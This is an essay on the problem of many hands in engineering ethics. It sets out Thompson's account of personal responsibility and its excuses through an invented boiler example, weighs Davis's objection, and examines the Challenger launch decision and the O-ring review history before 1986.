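# The Problem of Many Hands in Engineering Organizations

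## What the problem of many hands is

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of saying who is responsible for an outcome to which many members of an organization contributed. In an invented example, a company made household boilers with spring-loaded safety valves. The designer chose a cheap alloy for the spring because the better one would have exceeded the cost target and the cheap one met the temperature limit in the specification. The tester ran twenty valves for 500 hours, and one stuck. The company's procedure allowed one failure in twenty, so the tester passed the valve and described the failure in an appendix. The manager, two weeks behind schedule, read the first page of the test report, saw the word "passed" and signed. The executive saw a green mark beside the valve on a list of two hundred parts and approved the boiler for sale before winter. In the second winter, a valve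 stuck, the boiler burst, and two people died.

Any one of the four could have stopped the valve, and each can now point to the other three.

### Thompson's argument

The name comes from Dennis Thompson, a political theorist writing about governments. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) observed that many officials contribute in many ways to the decisions of a modern state, which makes it hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson called this hard "even in principle" in *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), a reprint of the essay. He rejected the two usual ways of dealing with it.

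Under hierarchical responsibility, the person at the top answers for everything, so the boiler company's executive answers for the spring. This at least identifies someone to hold responsible. According to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of anonymous study notes on the 1980 article (their host does not vouch for them), Thompson objected that real authority seldom follows a single chain of command and that people at the top control their subordinates imperfectly. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) also describes a familiar ritual in which a leader "takes responsibility", suffers little for it, and so cuts short the search for anybody else. If the boiler company's executive does this, nobody may ever read the appendix.

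Collective responsibility spreads the blame over the whole company instead. Either all its members are equally to blame or all are excused, whatever each one did. Imagine a second tester who wrote a memo against selling the valve. Most people would say that she is less responsible than the manager who signed, but the collective model can't distinguish between them. The model also still burdens individuals, since employees feel the effects of a fine and officers have to carry out the reforms. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) accepts fining organizations but objects to holding *only* the organization responsible. In *Restoring Responsibility*, he remarks that blaming "the organization or the system" is one of the most common ways for officials to avoid taking responsibility themselves.

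He defends personal responsibility, which rests on two criteria. A person is responsible for an outcome insofar as (1) the person's acts or omissions are a cause of it, and (2) the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The first is the causal criterion, or causal condition. The second is the volitional criterion. The part of it that concerns ignorance is often called the epistemic condition, which requires that the person knew, or should have known, what the act could lead to.

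Thompson's causal criterion is easy to meet. *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, J. Patrick Dobel's 1988 review of Thompson's 1987 book, quotes him calling it "deliberately weak." Under this criterion, a person is a cause if the outcome would not have happened but for what that person did or failed to do. All four people in the boiler company qualify on the facts above, but that does not make any of them *the* cause, or even an important one. Thompson says that singling out one contributor requires a further judgment about what people in that position normally do or ought to do. The executive's glance at a green mark may have contributed less than the tester's decision, but it may still deserve first mention if the executive had a duty to look harder.

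So the causal criterion works as a threshold. Degrees of responsibility come in with the volitional one.

### The excuses, and when they fail

Each criterion has its own excuses, and most of Thompson's effort goes into these.

The excuse from alternative cause, "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have," challenges the causal criterion. The tester can say this with some plausibility, because the colleague on the next shift would have applied the same one-in-twenty rule. Thompson grants that the factual claim is true more often in organizations than in private life, since people in organizations are replaceable. But if the excuse clears the tester, it also clears the colleague and every other tester on the roster, so nobody is responsible for passing the valve, even though one of them plainly passed it.

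He therefore amends the test so that an act also counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. Suppose two managers each had the power to release the valve alone, and both signed. Neither signature was necessary, because the other was sufficient. But each would have been necessary without the other, so both count as causes.

According to Wikisum's notes, Thompson allows the excuse when the fault or its consequences are fairly harmless, or when the person can add that a replacement would have done worse. The notes give the example of Kurt Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed in his post to keep it from somebody more willing. His defence is really a different one, because it claims that staying was right, not that it made no difference. The notes also cover a related excuse, "it's not my job", which can succeed when the office really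 is remote from the harm. For an adviser, whether it succeeds depends on how much influence the advice had.

How easily we can identify who is responsible depends largely on how we describe the outcome. It is hard to say who caused two deaths in a cellar when the causes include alloys, rules, schedules and a householder who skipped the annual service. It is easier to say who left a stuck valve without follow-up, because only a few people did.

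The manager and the executive both plead ignorance. That excuse fails if the ignorance is deliberate, as when an executive arranges not to hear things, or if it is negligent. The manager had the appendix, so the manager's excuse clearly fails. The executive's case is harder, since no one can expect the head of a company to know about one spring. Thompson argues that executives can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if mistakes of that kind were probable. Somebody who rewards staff for getting a product out before winter should expect them to read test results generously, and should take precautions against it. How much care to demand depends in part on how serious the harm would be and on whether blame would deter anyone.

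The designer pleads compulsion, saying that the cost target left no choice. According to Thompson, officials who say this usually mean that they did not choose their options, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. Having few options does not remove responsibility, but one has to identify which alternatives were realistically open and judge the person on those. The designer could not have had the better alloy, but could have written that the cheap one needed a longer test.

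Dobel explains that responsibility therefore comes in degrees. People with more knowledge, more resources or better access are more responsible, and responsibility also follows a person from one job to the next. He uses an example from Thompson's book, Abe Beame, who was mayor of New York during the city's fiscal crisis of the 1970s. Thompson did not blame Beame for the measures he had to take as mayor to control the crisis. He gave him a great share of the blame for the accounting practices behind it, because Beame had earlier been the city's controller and budget director. Similarly, if the boiler executive once ran the test department and wrote the one-in-twenty rule, that rule accounts for more of the executive's responsibility than the green mark does.

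### Five senses of responsibility, and the gap

"Responsible" has meant several things so far, and some disputes about many hands are only disputes about which meaning is intended. The philosophers of technology van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist (2013) list nine meanings in *Risk and Responsibility*. Four are descriptive: being a cause, having a role, having authority, and having the capacity to act responsibly. The other five are normative.

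| Sense | Direction | In the boiler company |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue | Forward-looking | The tester is the sort of person who takes a stuck valve seriously |
| Obligation | Forward-looking | The manager has to see to it that no unsafe valve leaves the factory |
| Accountability | Backward-looking | The executive owes the families an account of what happened, and of her part in it |
| Blameworthiness | Backward-looking | One can properly blame the manager for not reading the appendix |
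| Liability | Backward-looking | The company has to pay damages |

In a book on the subject, van de Poel and his co-authors define the problem of many hands more strictly than Thompson did. It occurs when it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but not to hold any individual in it responsible. They give a version of this responsibility gap for each of the five senses of responsibility. The distinction matters in practice because a court may order the boiler company to pay, which leaves no gap in liability, even though nobody in the company deserves blame.

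A responsibility gap is different from a lack of evidence. If the manager had read and understood the appendix, then deleted the message that proved it, somebody would be to blame but investigators could not show who, a problem that better archives would solve.

In a second version of the case, the records are perfect but the facts are different. The specification gives a limit of 90 degrees, the alloy is sound up to that temperature, and all twenty valves pass when tested at it. The manager reads every page and the executive asks sensible questions. A clerk in customer service knows that installers often set the boilers to 95 degrees, but has no reason to think that it matters. Everyone has taken reasonable care, so more evidence about any one of them only strengthens that person's defence. Yet the company had both facts, the 90-degree limit and the 95-degree settings, and could have put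 them together before it sold the boiler. The families can arguably blame the company but nobody in it.

The gap in responsibility is only arguable, because a sceptic will ask who arranged things so that the clerk's knowledge never reached the designer. If an executive should have made sure it did, that executive is responsible and there is no gap. Thompson calls this design responsibility, meaning responsibility for the structure of the organization. Philosophers have also used formal models of voting committees to study whether a gap can remain after every such attempt to find someone responsible.

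Thompson thinks that the search for responsible individuals can go much further than people usually take it, but that even after all the blame has been apportioned, the harm exceeds the sum of what the individuals did. This is not quite enough to show a gap in responsibility. A plumber working alone who fits the wrong spring in a moment's inattention may kill a family, and that harm is also out of all proportion to the fault, though only one person was involved. The 90-degree story differs because the organization could have prevented the harm with what it knew, yet none of its members could reasonably have been expected to do so. This is the feature to look for in a real case, and one can find it only after going through the excuses one by one.

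### From political theory to engineering

Thompson's cases involved mayors, advisers and presidents. His idea needed little adjustment to fit engineering, because engineers also work in large organizations where work passes from person to person. Helen Nissenbaum had applied the idea to computing by 1996, and at Delft University of Technology van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist made it part of the ethics of risk. They argue that technology has increased human control over the environment, so people now ask who was responsible even after an earthquake, for example who approved the buildings, but the number of people involved makes the question harder to answer. They add that modern actions often impose a risk of harm rather than direct harm.

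Thompson treated the problem as a difficulty in finding who was responsible, and he wrote mainly to show that officials could not use it as an excuse. Engineering courses have since tended to use the term for situations in which there is no responsible person to find. Oxford University Press' *The problem of many hands*, a chapter summary for an engineering ethics textbook, describes a "gap" between the group and its members, which arises when it is "difficult or impossible" to assign responsibility to each member. That phrase covers both of the situations that the boiler stories were meant to distinguish.

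A teaching example from Delft has the same trouble. In TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *The Problem of Many Hands*, one person studies the atomic properties of a new fire-resistant material, a second designs firemen's outfits from it, a third is the fire brigade director who hired the designer, and a fourth cleans the outfits. The material turns out to cause cancer when it touches washing powder, and the cleaner dies. The course teaches that none of the individuals can be responsible. But the designer could expect the outfits to be washed, so before agreeing, Thompson would want to know whether the designer had asked how washing would affect the material, and whether anybody could have found out. If no test known at the time would have shown the danger, the designer has a good excuse. It is then hard to see why the group should be to blame either, and if the group isn't responsible, there is no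 gap between its responsibility and that of its members.

### Davis's objection

Michael Davis, a philosopher at the Illinois Institute of Technology, denies that engineers face a responsibility gap. In *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*, Davis (2010) rejects seven arguments that technology or organization makes it impossible to hold engineers responsible, including the argument from many hands. He reads Thompson's problem as one of missing information, at least as old as the question of whether Henry II was responsible for the murder of Thomas Becket.

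Davis's main and more original point is that all seven arguments assume that the facts of a situation settle who is responsible, and overlook that people can *take* responsibility. Many hands is a puzzle for outsiders trying to work out who on a committee is responsible. The members know at least how they voted, and one of them can accept responsibility without knowing how much he or she contributed, as President Truman did with "The buck stops here". Davis argues that engineers have done this as a profession. They investigate failures and report what they find, and they can begin before anyone knows who was at fault.

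This lets him answer the boiler company's excuses briefly. The first is that another engineer would have approved the spring. An engineer who kept to the profession's standards would not have, and even an employer looking for one who ignores those standards has a reason not to hire that person. The second is that the company left the designer no choice. He replies that the designer had choices, though no attractive ones, and that companies hire engineers for their judgment, which presupposes more than one option. The third is that the designer didn't know about the 95 degrees. In that case, the designer should still explain what happened and help prevent it from happening again.

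Much of this is right, and Davis and Thompson are closer on the excuses than Davis's tone suggests. The best answer to Davis starts from his own last reply, where he concedes that ignorance frees engineers from blame and adds that blame is the kind of responsibility engineers as such care about least. But that concession is the whole issue in the 90-degree story, where nobody is blameworthy even though the designer owes an account and a better valve. Davis has shown that a gap in blame need not bring a gap in accountability or forward-looking obligation, but not that there is no gap in blame. He also reads Thompson as lacking information, which fits badly with the words "even in principle" and worse with the 2017 essay, where the problem persists after one has identified everyone who made a mistake.

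A second difficulty is Davis's reliance on the engineering profession. He admits that engineers who cannot coordinate can rightly plead helplessness, but he says that engineers can coordinate because professional societies set standards that bind every employer in a market. Of the four people in the boiler company, however, perhaps only the designer belongs to such a society. The tester may be a technician, the manager may have come from sales and the executive from a bank, and no engineering code applies to them.

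Some technical fields have no such society. Spruit, Hoople and Rolfe (2015), in *Just a Cog in the Machine?*, looked at nanotechnology at the University of California, Berkeley, where over 100 faculty in ten departments work on it. Nanotechnology researchers make tools that other people turn into products, sometimes decades later, so no individual researcher can foresee or steer the results. The researchers also don't form a group that could. On the account that Spruit and colleagues use, a collective agent has a way of making group decisions, common aims, and roles assigned to members for reaching those aims. The Berkeley researchers shared laboratories and seminars but had none of these three features. Spruit and colleagues conclude that researchers in this position have a duty to organize themselves into a group that can act responsibly. Their evidence comes from one campus, described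 by three doctoral students, two of whom worked there. Even so, if individuals have a duty to create the body that could take responsibility, that body does not exist yet, and they cannot yet use Davis's remedy.

### Why a gap matters

Davis also asks why blame should be so important. For an engineer on the morning after the accident, fixing the machine is probably more important. But three things go wrong when nobody answers for a disaster, or when the wrong person does.

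The problem of many hands is unfair, first of all to victims. The families of the two people in the cellar may get a cheque from the boiler company without ever meeting a person who has to explain why the valve was on sale, and compensation does not replace that explanation. The report of the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 held no individual accountable, and Thompson notes that victims' families were among its critics. The problem can also be unfair to whoever gets blamed, since the pressure to name somebody may fall on a person who could have done little. In the boiler company that would be the tester, who followed the rule and whose signature is on the form.

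The problem of many hands also weakens incentives. Thompson argues that sanctions work on people who can reasonably believe they are responsible for what is being sanctioned. If a tester is punished for applying the company's own rule, the other testers learn that punishment is a matter of luck. A manager who skipped the appendix has no particular reason to read the next one when only the company is fined. Thompson adds that people who share a task with many others are less likely to see that they bear any responsibility. Thompson supports this claim with reasoning, not measurement, but it sounds plausible for almost any organization.

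The remaining harm is that nobody learns from the failure. The September 11 commission chose not to blame individuals, and one of its chairmen later said that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Thompson thinks the decision was understandable but damaging. The commissioners attributed the disaster to causes such as a "failure of imagination" and wrote that "information was not shared" without saying who had failed to share it, so readers cannot tell which office to redesign. For example, the report did not settle whether the national security adviser had neglected the terrorist threat or whether a change in the counterterrorism office's rank had cut off the people warning about it, and the two problems would need different remedies.

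The same applies to the boiler company. It needs a more careful manager if this one could have read twelve pages but read only one. But if the form that reached the manager had a single box for the result, with room only for "passed" or "failed", a more careful manager would sign the next form too.

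## Challenger, January 1986: engineers' judgment and managers' judgment

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the booster motors in Utah, had advised NASA to wait for warmer weather because they feared the seals in those joints would fail in the cold. Unlike anyone at the boiler company, the Thiokol engineers who knew the seals best put the facts together in time. They told their managers and NASA but could not persuade them to delay the launch.

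Most of what we know about that night comes from the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). The commission took sworn testimony within weeks of the accident, but the witnesses relied largely on memory and sometimes disagreed about who said what.

### The joint

Thiokol shipped each motor in segments, and workers joined them at Kennedy Space Center. At each joint, the edge of one segment fitted into a slot in the next. Two rubber O-rings, each 0.28 inches thick, ran around the joint one behind the other to keep the gas in, with a layer of putty to shield them. When the motor lit, gas pressure was supposed to push the primary O-ring across its groove and into the gap. The same pressure bent the metal parts away from each other, so the gap widened while the ring was trying to fill it.

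Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialized in the seals, had estimated that the secondary O-ring was likely to work as a backup for the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, less likely to work from 170 to 330 milliseconds, and unreliable after that. NASA had classed the joint as Criticality 1 since December 1982, meaning that it had no backup and that its failure could destroy the shuttle.

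Cold makes rubber stiff and grease thick. Boisjoly compared using a cold O-ring to shoving a brick into a crack, and said a warm one was more like a sponge. His colleague Arnold Thompson had squeezed short pieces of O-ring between metal plates and then drawn the plates apart. At 100°F the rubber never lost contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. The plates also separated more slowly than a real joint opens, so the test was less demanding than actual use.

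The engineers relied on two earlier flights in which gas had blown past O-rings. In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its O-rings at a calculated 53°F, the coldest until then. Boisjoly inspected the motors afterwards and found grease "black just like coal" between the rings, over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. A flight in October 1985 at 75°F also had soot behind a primary ring, but it was greyer and covered an arc of about 40 degrees.

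### The night of 27 January

High winds stopped the launch attempt on the 27th, and NASA rescheduled the launch for 9:38 the next morning. At about 1 p.m. Eastern time, a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters, asked Thiokol whether the cold was a concern. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, called the engineers together in Utah. Then he telephoned Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at Kennedy, who obtained a forecast of 22°F overnight and 26°F at launch. McDonald asked his colleagues in Utah to recommend a launch temperature and insisted that this be an engineering decision.

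During a short call at 5:45, Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, understood Thiokol to be asking for a delay. He advised his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme from Houston. Reinartz thought Thiokol had only raised questions, and he did not alert Aldrich.

The main call began at about 8:45, with 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. The engineers had had a few hours to prepare, and many of their charts were handwritten. Boisjoly and Thompson presented the soot and the rubber tests. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, but that the cold was moving "away from goodness". Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F.

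Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, asked Joseph Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, for his view. Kilminster would not go against his engineers. Mulloy replied that the data showed no clear link between temperature and leaks, since a warm flight had leaked too, and that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Several witnesses remembered him asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. Mulloy said he had been pointing out what a 53°F rule could lead to. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it.

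Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line to caucus. Just before the break, McDonald remarked that the cold would hurt the primary ring more than the secondary one, which a leak test had already pushed to the correct side of its groove. He meant this as a warning about the primary ring. Hardy took it as support for launching, and Jerald Mason, who ran Thiokol's Utah operations, later told the Rogers Commission that McDonald's remark was the main reason for the caucus.

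The caucus lasted half an hour. Thompson went up to the managers and sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed them the photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they were getting nowhere. In an account on the Online Ethics Center's site, Boisjoly recalls Mason asking in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. Mason said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. He then polled Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, the head of the space division, and all three agreed to launch. Mason testified that he did not poll the engineers because he already knew they would not be unanimous.

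At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy wanted the recommendation in writing. McDonald refused to sign it, and Kilminster signed and faxed it. Half an hour later Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas where ships were to recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings.

| Person | What he knew | What he could decide | What he said |
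|---|---|---|---|
| Boisjoly and Thompson, Thiokol engineers | The soot and the rubber tests, at first hand | Nothing; they could only advise | Against launching, before and during the caucus |
| McDonald, Thiokol at Kennedy | The engineers' case, but not what happened in the caucus | Whether to put his own name to the launch | Refused to sign and argued for delay |
| Lund, vice president of engineering | The engineers' case and Boisjoly's written warning of July 1985 | Engineering's recommendation | Against, then for |
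| Kilminster, booster programme | The engineers' case | Whether to sign for Thiokol | Against, then for |
| Wiggins, space division | What he heard that evening | His vote in the poll | For |
| Mason, head of Utah operations | That Boisjoly and Thompson still objected | Thiokol's final position | For |
| Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager | The O-ring history, but not what happened in the caucus | Whether to accept the boosters as ready | The data did not show a temperature effect |
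| Reinartz, Marshall's shuttle manager | That Thiokol had first said no | Whether to tell Aldrich | Asked for objections; told Aldrich nothing about the O-rings |
| Hardy, Marshall engineering | The data, but not that Thiokol's engineers still objected | Marshall's engineering advice | Appalled, but would not overrule Thiokol |
| Lovingood, Marshall's deputy shuttle manager | That Thiokol seemed to want a delay | Nothing; he advised Reinartz | Alert Aldrich |
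| William Lucas, director of Marshall | That Thiokol had raised a concern and settled it | Whether to object, though he was outside the launch chain | Nothing to Aldrich |
| Aldrich and his superior, Jesse Moore | Nothing of the dispute | Whether to launch | Approved the launch |

By the end of the evening, neither Thiokol nor NASA was providing an independent check, because each was relying on the other's judgment. Hardy would not launch without Thiokol's consent, so he treated its approval as a safeguard. Lund, who had to give that approval, had begun to doubt his own recommendation because Hardy and Mulloy rejected it. He testified that he had "great confidence" in the NASA people.

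It would be hard to call this a responsibility gap, however. Rogers asked Mason whether he had realized that he and his colleagues were in effect deciding to launch, and Mason said yes. He and Lund could have kept to the first recommendation, and both had heard why the engineers feared a disaster. They meet Thompson's causal criterion, and they also meet his volitional criterion unless they had good reasons to dismiss the danger.

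### What the temperature data supported

The engineers had good evidence that cold made the seals worse but very little evidence of how much worse. Their figure of 53°F was the lowest temperature in their flight experience, not a calculated limit, and the flight at that temperature had the worst soot. Neil Armstrong, the commission's vice chairman, asked Lund why a cautious engineer would not have chosen 57 or 62 degrees. Lund answered that there was no clear dividing line. The recommendation was easy to attack because it looked like a threshold and nobody could defend it as one.

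The evidence for launching at 29°F, the predicted O-ring temperature, was weaker. Thiokol had fired test motors on cold days, the coldest at 36°F, but it had kept them in a heated building until about six hours before firing, and technicians had repaired the putty by hand. Small tests with cold gas at 30°F had shown no leak, but the gap in the test rig did not open. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Boisjoly and Thompson whether they had any data or analysis on the joint at 30°F, and both said no.

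The only new argument in the caucus was that the O-rings had a safety margin. In earlier tests an O-ring had still sealed after engineers cut away 0.125 inches of it, about three times the worst erosion on the January 1985 flight. Boisjoly accepted the margin but thought it was irrelevant, because those tests covered a jet of gas striking a ring without getting past it. He feared that a stiff ring would not move into place in time and that gas would flow past it, which erodes a ring much faster. The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the commission, asked Mason how partial damage on one flight could show that the next flight would not suffer three times as much. Mason replied that this was the judgment they had to make in the end.

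The statistician Edward Tufte thought the engineers could have made their case better. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he criticized their charts for scattering the evidence and leaving out the flights without damage. He redrew the data as a single plot of damage against temperature, on which the forecast for 28 January was far colder than any earlier flight. The commission had made a similar comparison and found that all four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below had suffered heat damage to a ring, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

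Boisjoly and his colleagues defend the engineers in their reply, *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues 1996), a lecture that they expanded into a journal article in 2002. They point out that the engineers had asked for the data needed to explain the January 1985 leak but had not received them, and had already warned that further flights could be catastrophic. In the article they also object to Tufte's plot because it tracks damage in general, when the engineers were worried about gas getting past the ring, and because it mixes air temperatures with O-ring temperatures.

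The objection to the plot is strong, because Boisjoly had testified that erosion taken alone looked random. But Tufte is right that leaving out the undamaged flights hurt the engineers' case. Lund told the Rogers Commission that he had doubts partly because ten motors between 53°F and 75°F had let no gas past. A complete chart would have shown him that no flight below 66°F had escaped heat damage. That might not have changed his vote, since a chart of past flights cannot establish what happens 24 degrees below the coldest of them. It also seems unfair to judge handwritten charts from a single afternoon as if they were a publication, especially when the engineers who drew them were trying to stop the launch.

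### Whose decision was it?

The textbook *Engineering Ethics*, by Charles Harris, Michael Pritchard and Michael Rabins, uses the Challenger launch to distinguish two kinds of decision. A proper engineering decision should be made by engineers or governed by engineering standards, because it requires technical expertise or falls under the profession's ethical standards, above all the duty to protect people's safety. A proper management decision concerns the organization's well-being, including cost, schedule and morale, and must not force engineers to compromise their own standards unacceptably.

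On these definitions the launch was an engineering decision. Mason argued that the data could not give an answer, so it took "a judgment, rather than a precise engineering calculation". But engineers make judgments all the time, and a question about rubber at 29°F is still an engineering question when the answer is uncertain. Mason also testified that the caucus had dealt only with flight safety and had not discussed the schedule. If so, nothing it discussed required Lund to put on his management hat.

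A defender of Mason could reply that engineers can estimate a risk but have no special authority over how much risk is worth taking. Every shuttle flight could kill its crew, and somebody has to decide whether a flight is worth that risk. Boisjoly himself respected a manager's right to hear the engineers and then decide. The textbook's distinction allows for this, since one decision can have both engineering and management parts. To accept a risk, though, a manager has to know how large it is and what the organization gets in return. The managers who took over the decision in Utah had no estimate of the risk, and the organization had little to gain by launching that day. When one commissioner, General Donald Kutyna, asked why they could not have waited a day, Mason said that waiting would have gained no information, and Kutyna replied that it would have brought a higher temperature.

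Michael Davis, who denies that engineers face a responsibility gap, discussed this meeting in an earlier essay, *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991). He argues that engineers learn to attend to things and managers to people. Lund, when asked to think like a manager, would weigh the unhappy customer, his superior and the company's future. As an engineer, he should have put safety first because the profession's shared standards require it.

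Some of the testimony fits this account well. Mason said that he knew his people well enough to judge the feelings of those who kept quiet, and he counted two of them as supporters of the launch without asking them. But Hardy was an engineering director, and he discussed the data with his own advisers at Marshall during the caucus and reported that none of them disagreed with him. Mulloy's argument was also technical. Some engineers read the data differently and favoured launching, so giving the decision to "the engineers" would not have settled it without a rule for deciding when the evidence is inconclusive.

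### Who has to prove what

Before a normal launch, the contractor had to prove that its hardware was ready. McDonald described these readiness reviews as unpleasant because Marshall questioned every small defect, and he thought they should be. On the 27th, he felt that Thiokol had to prove that its hardware was not ready. Lund said the same: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He said he noticed this only several days later. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager who was in the room, had the same impression.

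Others disagreed. Mason thought the pressure was in the normal range, Kilminster did not feel he had to prove the launch unsafe, and Hardy considered the discussion typical of a readiness review. Both groups may be describing the same behaviour. Marshall's managers habitually challenged whatever the contractor told them. This protected the crew when the contractor said it was ready to launch, but when it said it was not, the same hard questions pushed towards a launch, whether or not anyone intended it.

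Thiokol also could not have met the demand to prove that the joints would fail. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that five of Challenger's six joints held, so such a proof would have been wrong about most of them. The danger was a higher probability of failure, which the engineers could not have proved in an evening from two flights and some bench tests.

The same thing happened with another contractor the next morning. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, could not predict where ice from the launch pad would fly and would not assure NASA that the launch was safe. Aldrich did not treat this as an objection. The Rogers Commission found that Rockwell had been ambiguous and that the ice did not cause the accident, but it also remarked that NASA seemed to want the contractor to prove the launch was unsafe. Aldrich had not taken part in the call with Thiokol, so the pattern was not just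 a matter of Mulloy's temperament.

An absolute demand for proof of safety would not work either, since it would ground every shuttle. Armstrong described how test pilots start from what they have flown and analysed, then say how much further they are prepared to go on the next flight. Thiokol went from 53°F to 29°F in one step and set no lower limit, though Lund agreed that he would have stood by a refusal at 9 or 10 degrees. A reasonable rule for a Criticality 1 part would require whoever wants to leave the tested range to show that the evidence covers the step. Under that rule, it would have mattered much less whether Lund was deciding as an engineer or as a manager.

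The burden of proof also depends on how safe people believe the machine is. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ran from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, he noted, NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one shuttle. NASA actually lost two in the program's 135 flights, close to the engineers' end of the range. Feynman's figures do not show what Mulloy or Mason believed about this joint. But someone who accepts the managers' figure will want more evidence for a warning, and less for a reassurance, than someone who accepts the engineers' figure.

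### What the objectors still owed

Boisjoly had warned Lund in a memo of July 1985 that a joint failure could cost lives, and on January 27 he argued until the managers stopped listening. He testified that he had done all he could, but he could still have spoken when the line reopened. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and neither Boisjoly nor anyone else in Utah said that the engineers still objected. People at the other sites had not heard the caucus, and Lucas testified that he would have objected had he known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight.

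Boisjoly was still less to blame than Mason. To speak up, he would have had to contradict his own vice presidents, who had already heard him out, in front of their largest customer. But under the code of the U.S. National Society of Professional Engineers, engineers whose judgment is overruled where life is in danger should notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority, and the client was on the call. He probably had a duty to speak up but deserves little blame for failing to do so under such pressure.

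Boisjoly was harder on his colleagues. In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment* he calls those who kept silent in the teleconference "non-entities" and dismisses anything they said afterwards. Russell's testimony makes their silence easier to understand. He had wondered whether he would have the courage to say no if Mason asked him, but Mason never asked. He also thought that Boisjoly and Thompson had already made the case as well as anyone could. But Mason later counted silence as support, so an engineer who agrees with an objection should say so, even if he has nothing to add.

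McDonald went further than Boisjoly that night. After the call he told Mulloy and Reinartz that he would cancel the launch if it were up to him, because of the O-rings, the rough seas and the ice on the pad, and that he would not want to explain a decision to launch to a board of inquiry. They said they would pass his concerns on. He did not call Aldrich or Moore himself. Asked why, he told the Rogers Commission that he had been certain the matter would reach them, since he had spoken to two managers in the reporting line. That is a good excuse under the epistemic condition, because he had no reason to expect that they would leave out the most serious of his three points. Still, a telephone call would have taken little effort and would have reached the man who could stop the launch.

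Both men also owed an account of what had happened, whether or not they were to blame, and both gave one. McDonald told the commission about the teleconference, according to the Online Ethics Center, and Boisjoly handed over his memos and his notes from that night. How guilty people feel also doesn't closely match how much they are to blame. Ebeling, who had called the first meeting in Utah and is among the engineers in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger lingering guilt and lessons learned*, blamed himself for decades for not having argued harder.

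## The O-ring decisions before 1986: who knew what, and whom ignorance excuses

Ebeling blamed himself for what he failed to say on one evening. By then, shuttles had been returning with burned O-rings for more than four years, and many people at Thiokol and NASA had seen part of the evidence. Most of them could later say they had not known how dangerous the joint was. Whether that excuses them depends on what each had seen and could have been expected to find out.

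### The record

The first warning came in 1977, before any shuttle had flown, when Thiokol pressurized a motor case with water and the joint opened where its designers had expected it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then wrote two memos for his superior to sign. The second, in January 1979, called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable", and George Hardy, who ran the booster project at the time, got a copy. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received them.

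In November 1980, NASA rated the joint Criticality 1R. The R stood for redundancy, meaning that the second ring would seal if the first one failed. But according to the same entry, nobody could verify this once the motor reached about 40 percent of its maximum pressure. NASA dropped the R in December 1982, and the joint then no longer met the program's rule that the shuttle must survive the failure of such a part. Michael Weeks, a senior official in the space flight office at headquarters, signed a waiver of that rule in March 1983, a week before the next launch. He later said that people in the program had considered the booster one of their smallest worries. Glynn Lunney, who then managed the program from Houston, believed that both seals would still work unless the parts fit together unusually badly.

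The designers had expected hot gas never to touch the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it burned away 0.053 inches of one. Damage stayed rare until early 1984, when NASA raised the pressure of a leak test. After assembling a joint, technicians forced air between the two rings to check that they sealed. At 200 pounds per square inch, the air blew holes in the protective putty, and at ignition those holes directed jets of hot gas at the ring. The joints between segments, called field joints, were damaged on one of the first nine flights and on more than half of the flights after the change. Mulloy agreed that the test was helping to cause the damage, but NASA kept the higher pressure because at lower pressures the putty could hide a ring that did not seal.

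Thiokol calculated that a jet could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. From March 1984, this margin of about 5 percent was the argument for flying. In June 1985, Thiokol opened a joint at the nozzle of a motor that had flown in April. The first ring had lost 0.171 inches and had apparently never sealed. Only the second ring, which was also damaged, had held the gas in. Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, a formal notice that reviewers had to deal with the problem before each flight, but then waived it for six flights in a row.

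Every flight went through four levels of review. Contractors certified their hardware (Level IV), project managers at Marshall reviewed it (Level III), the program office in Houston reviewed it again (Level II), and headquarters held the final review about two weeks before launch (Level I).

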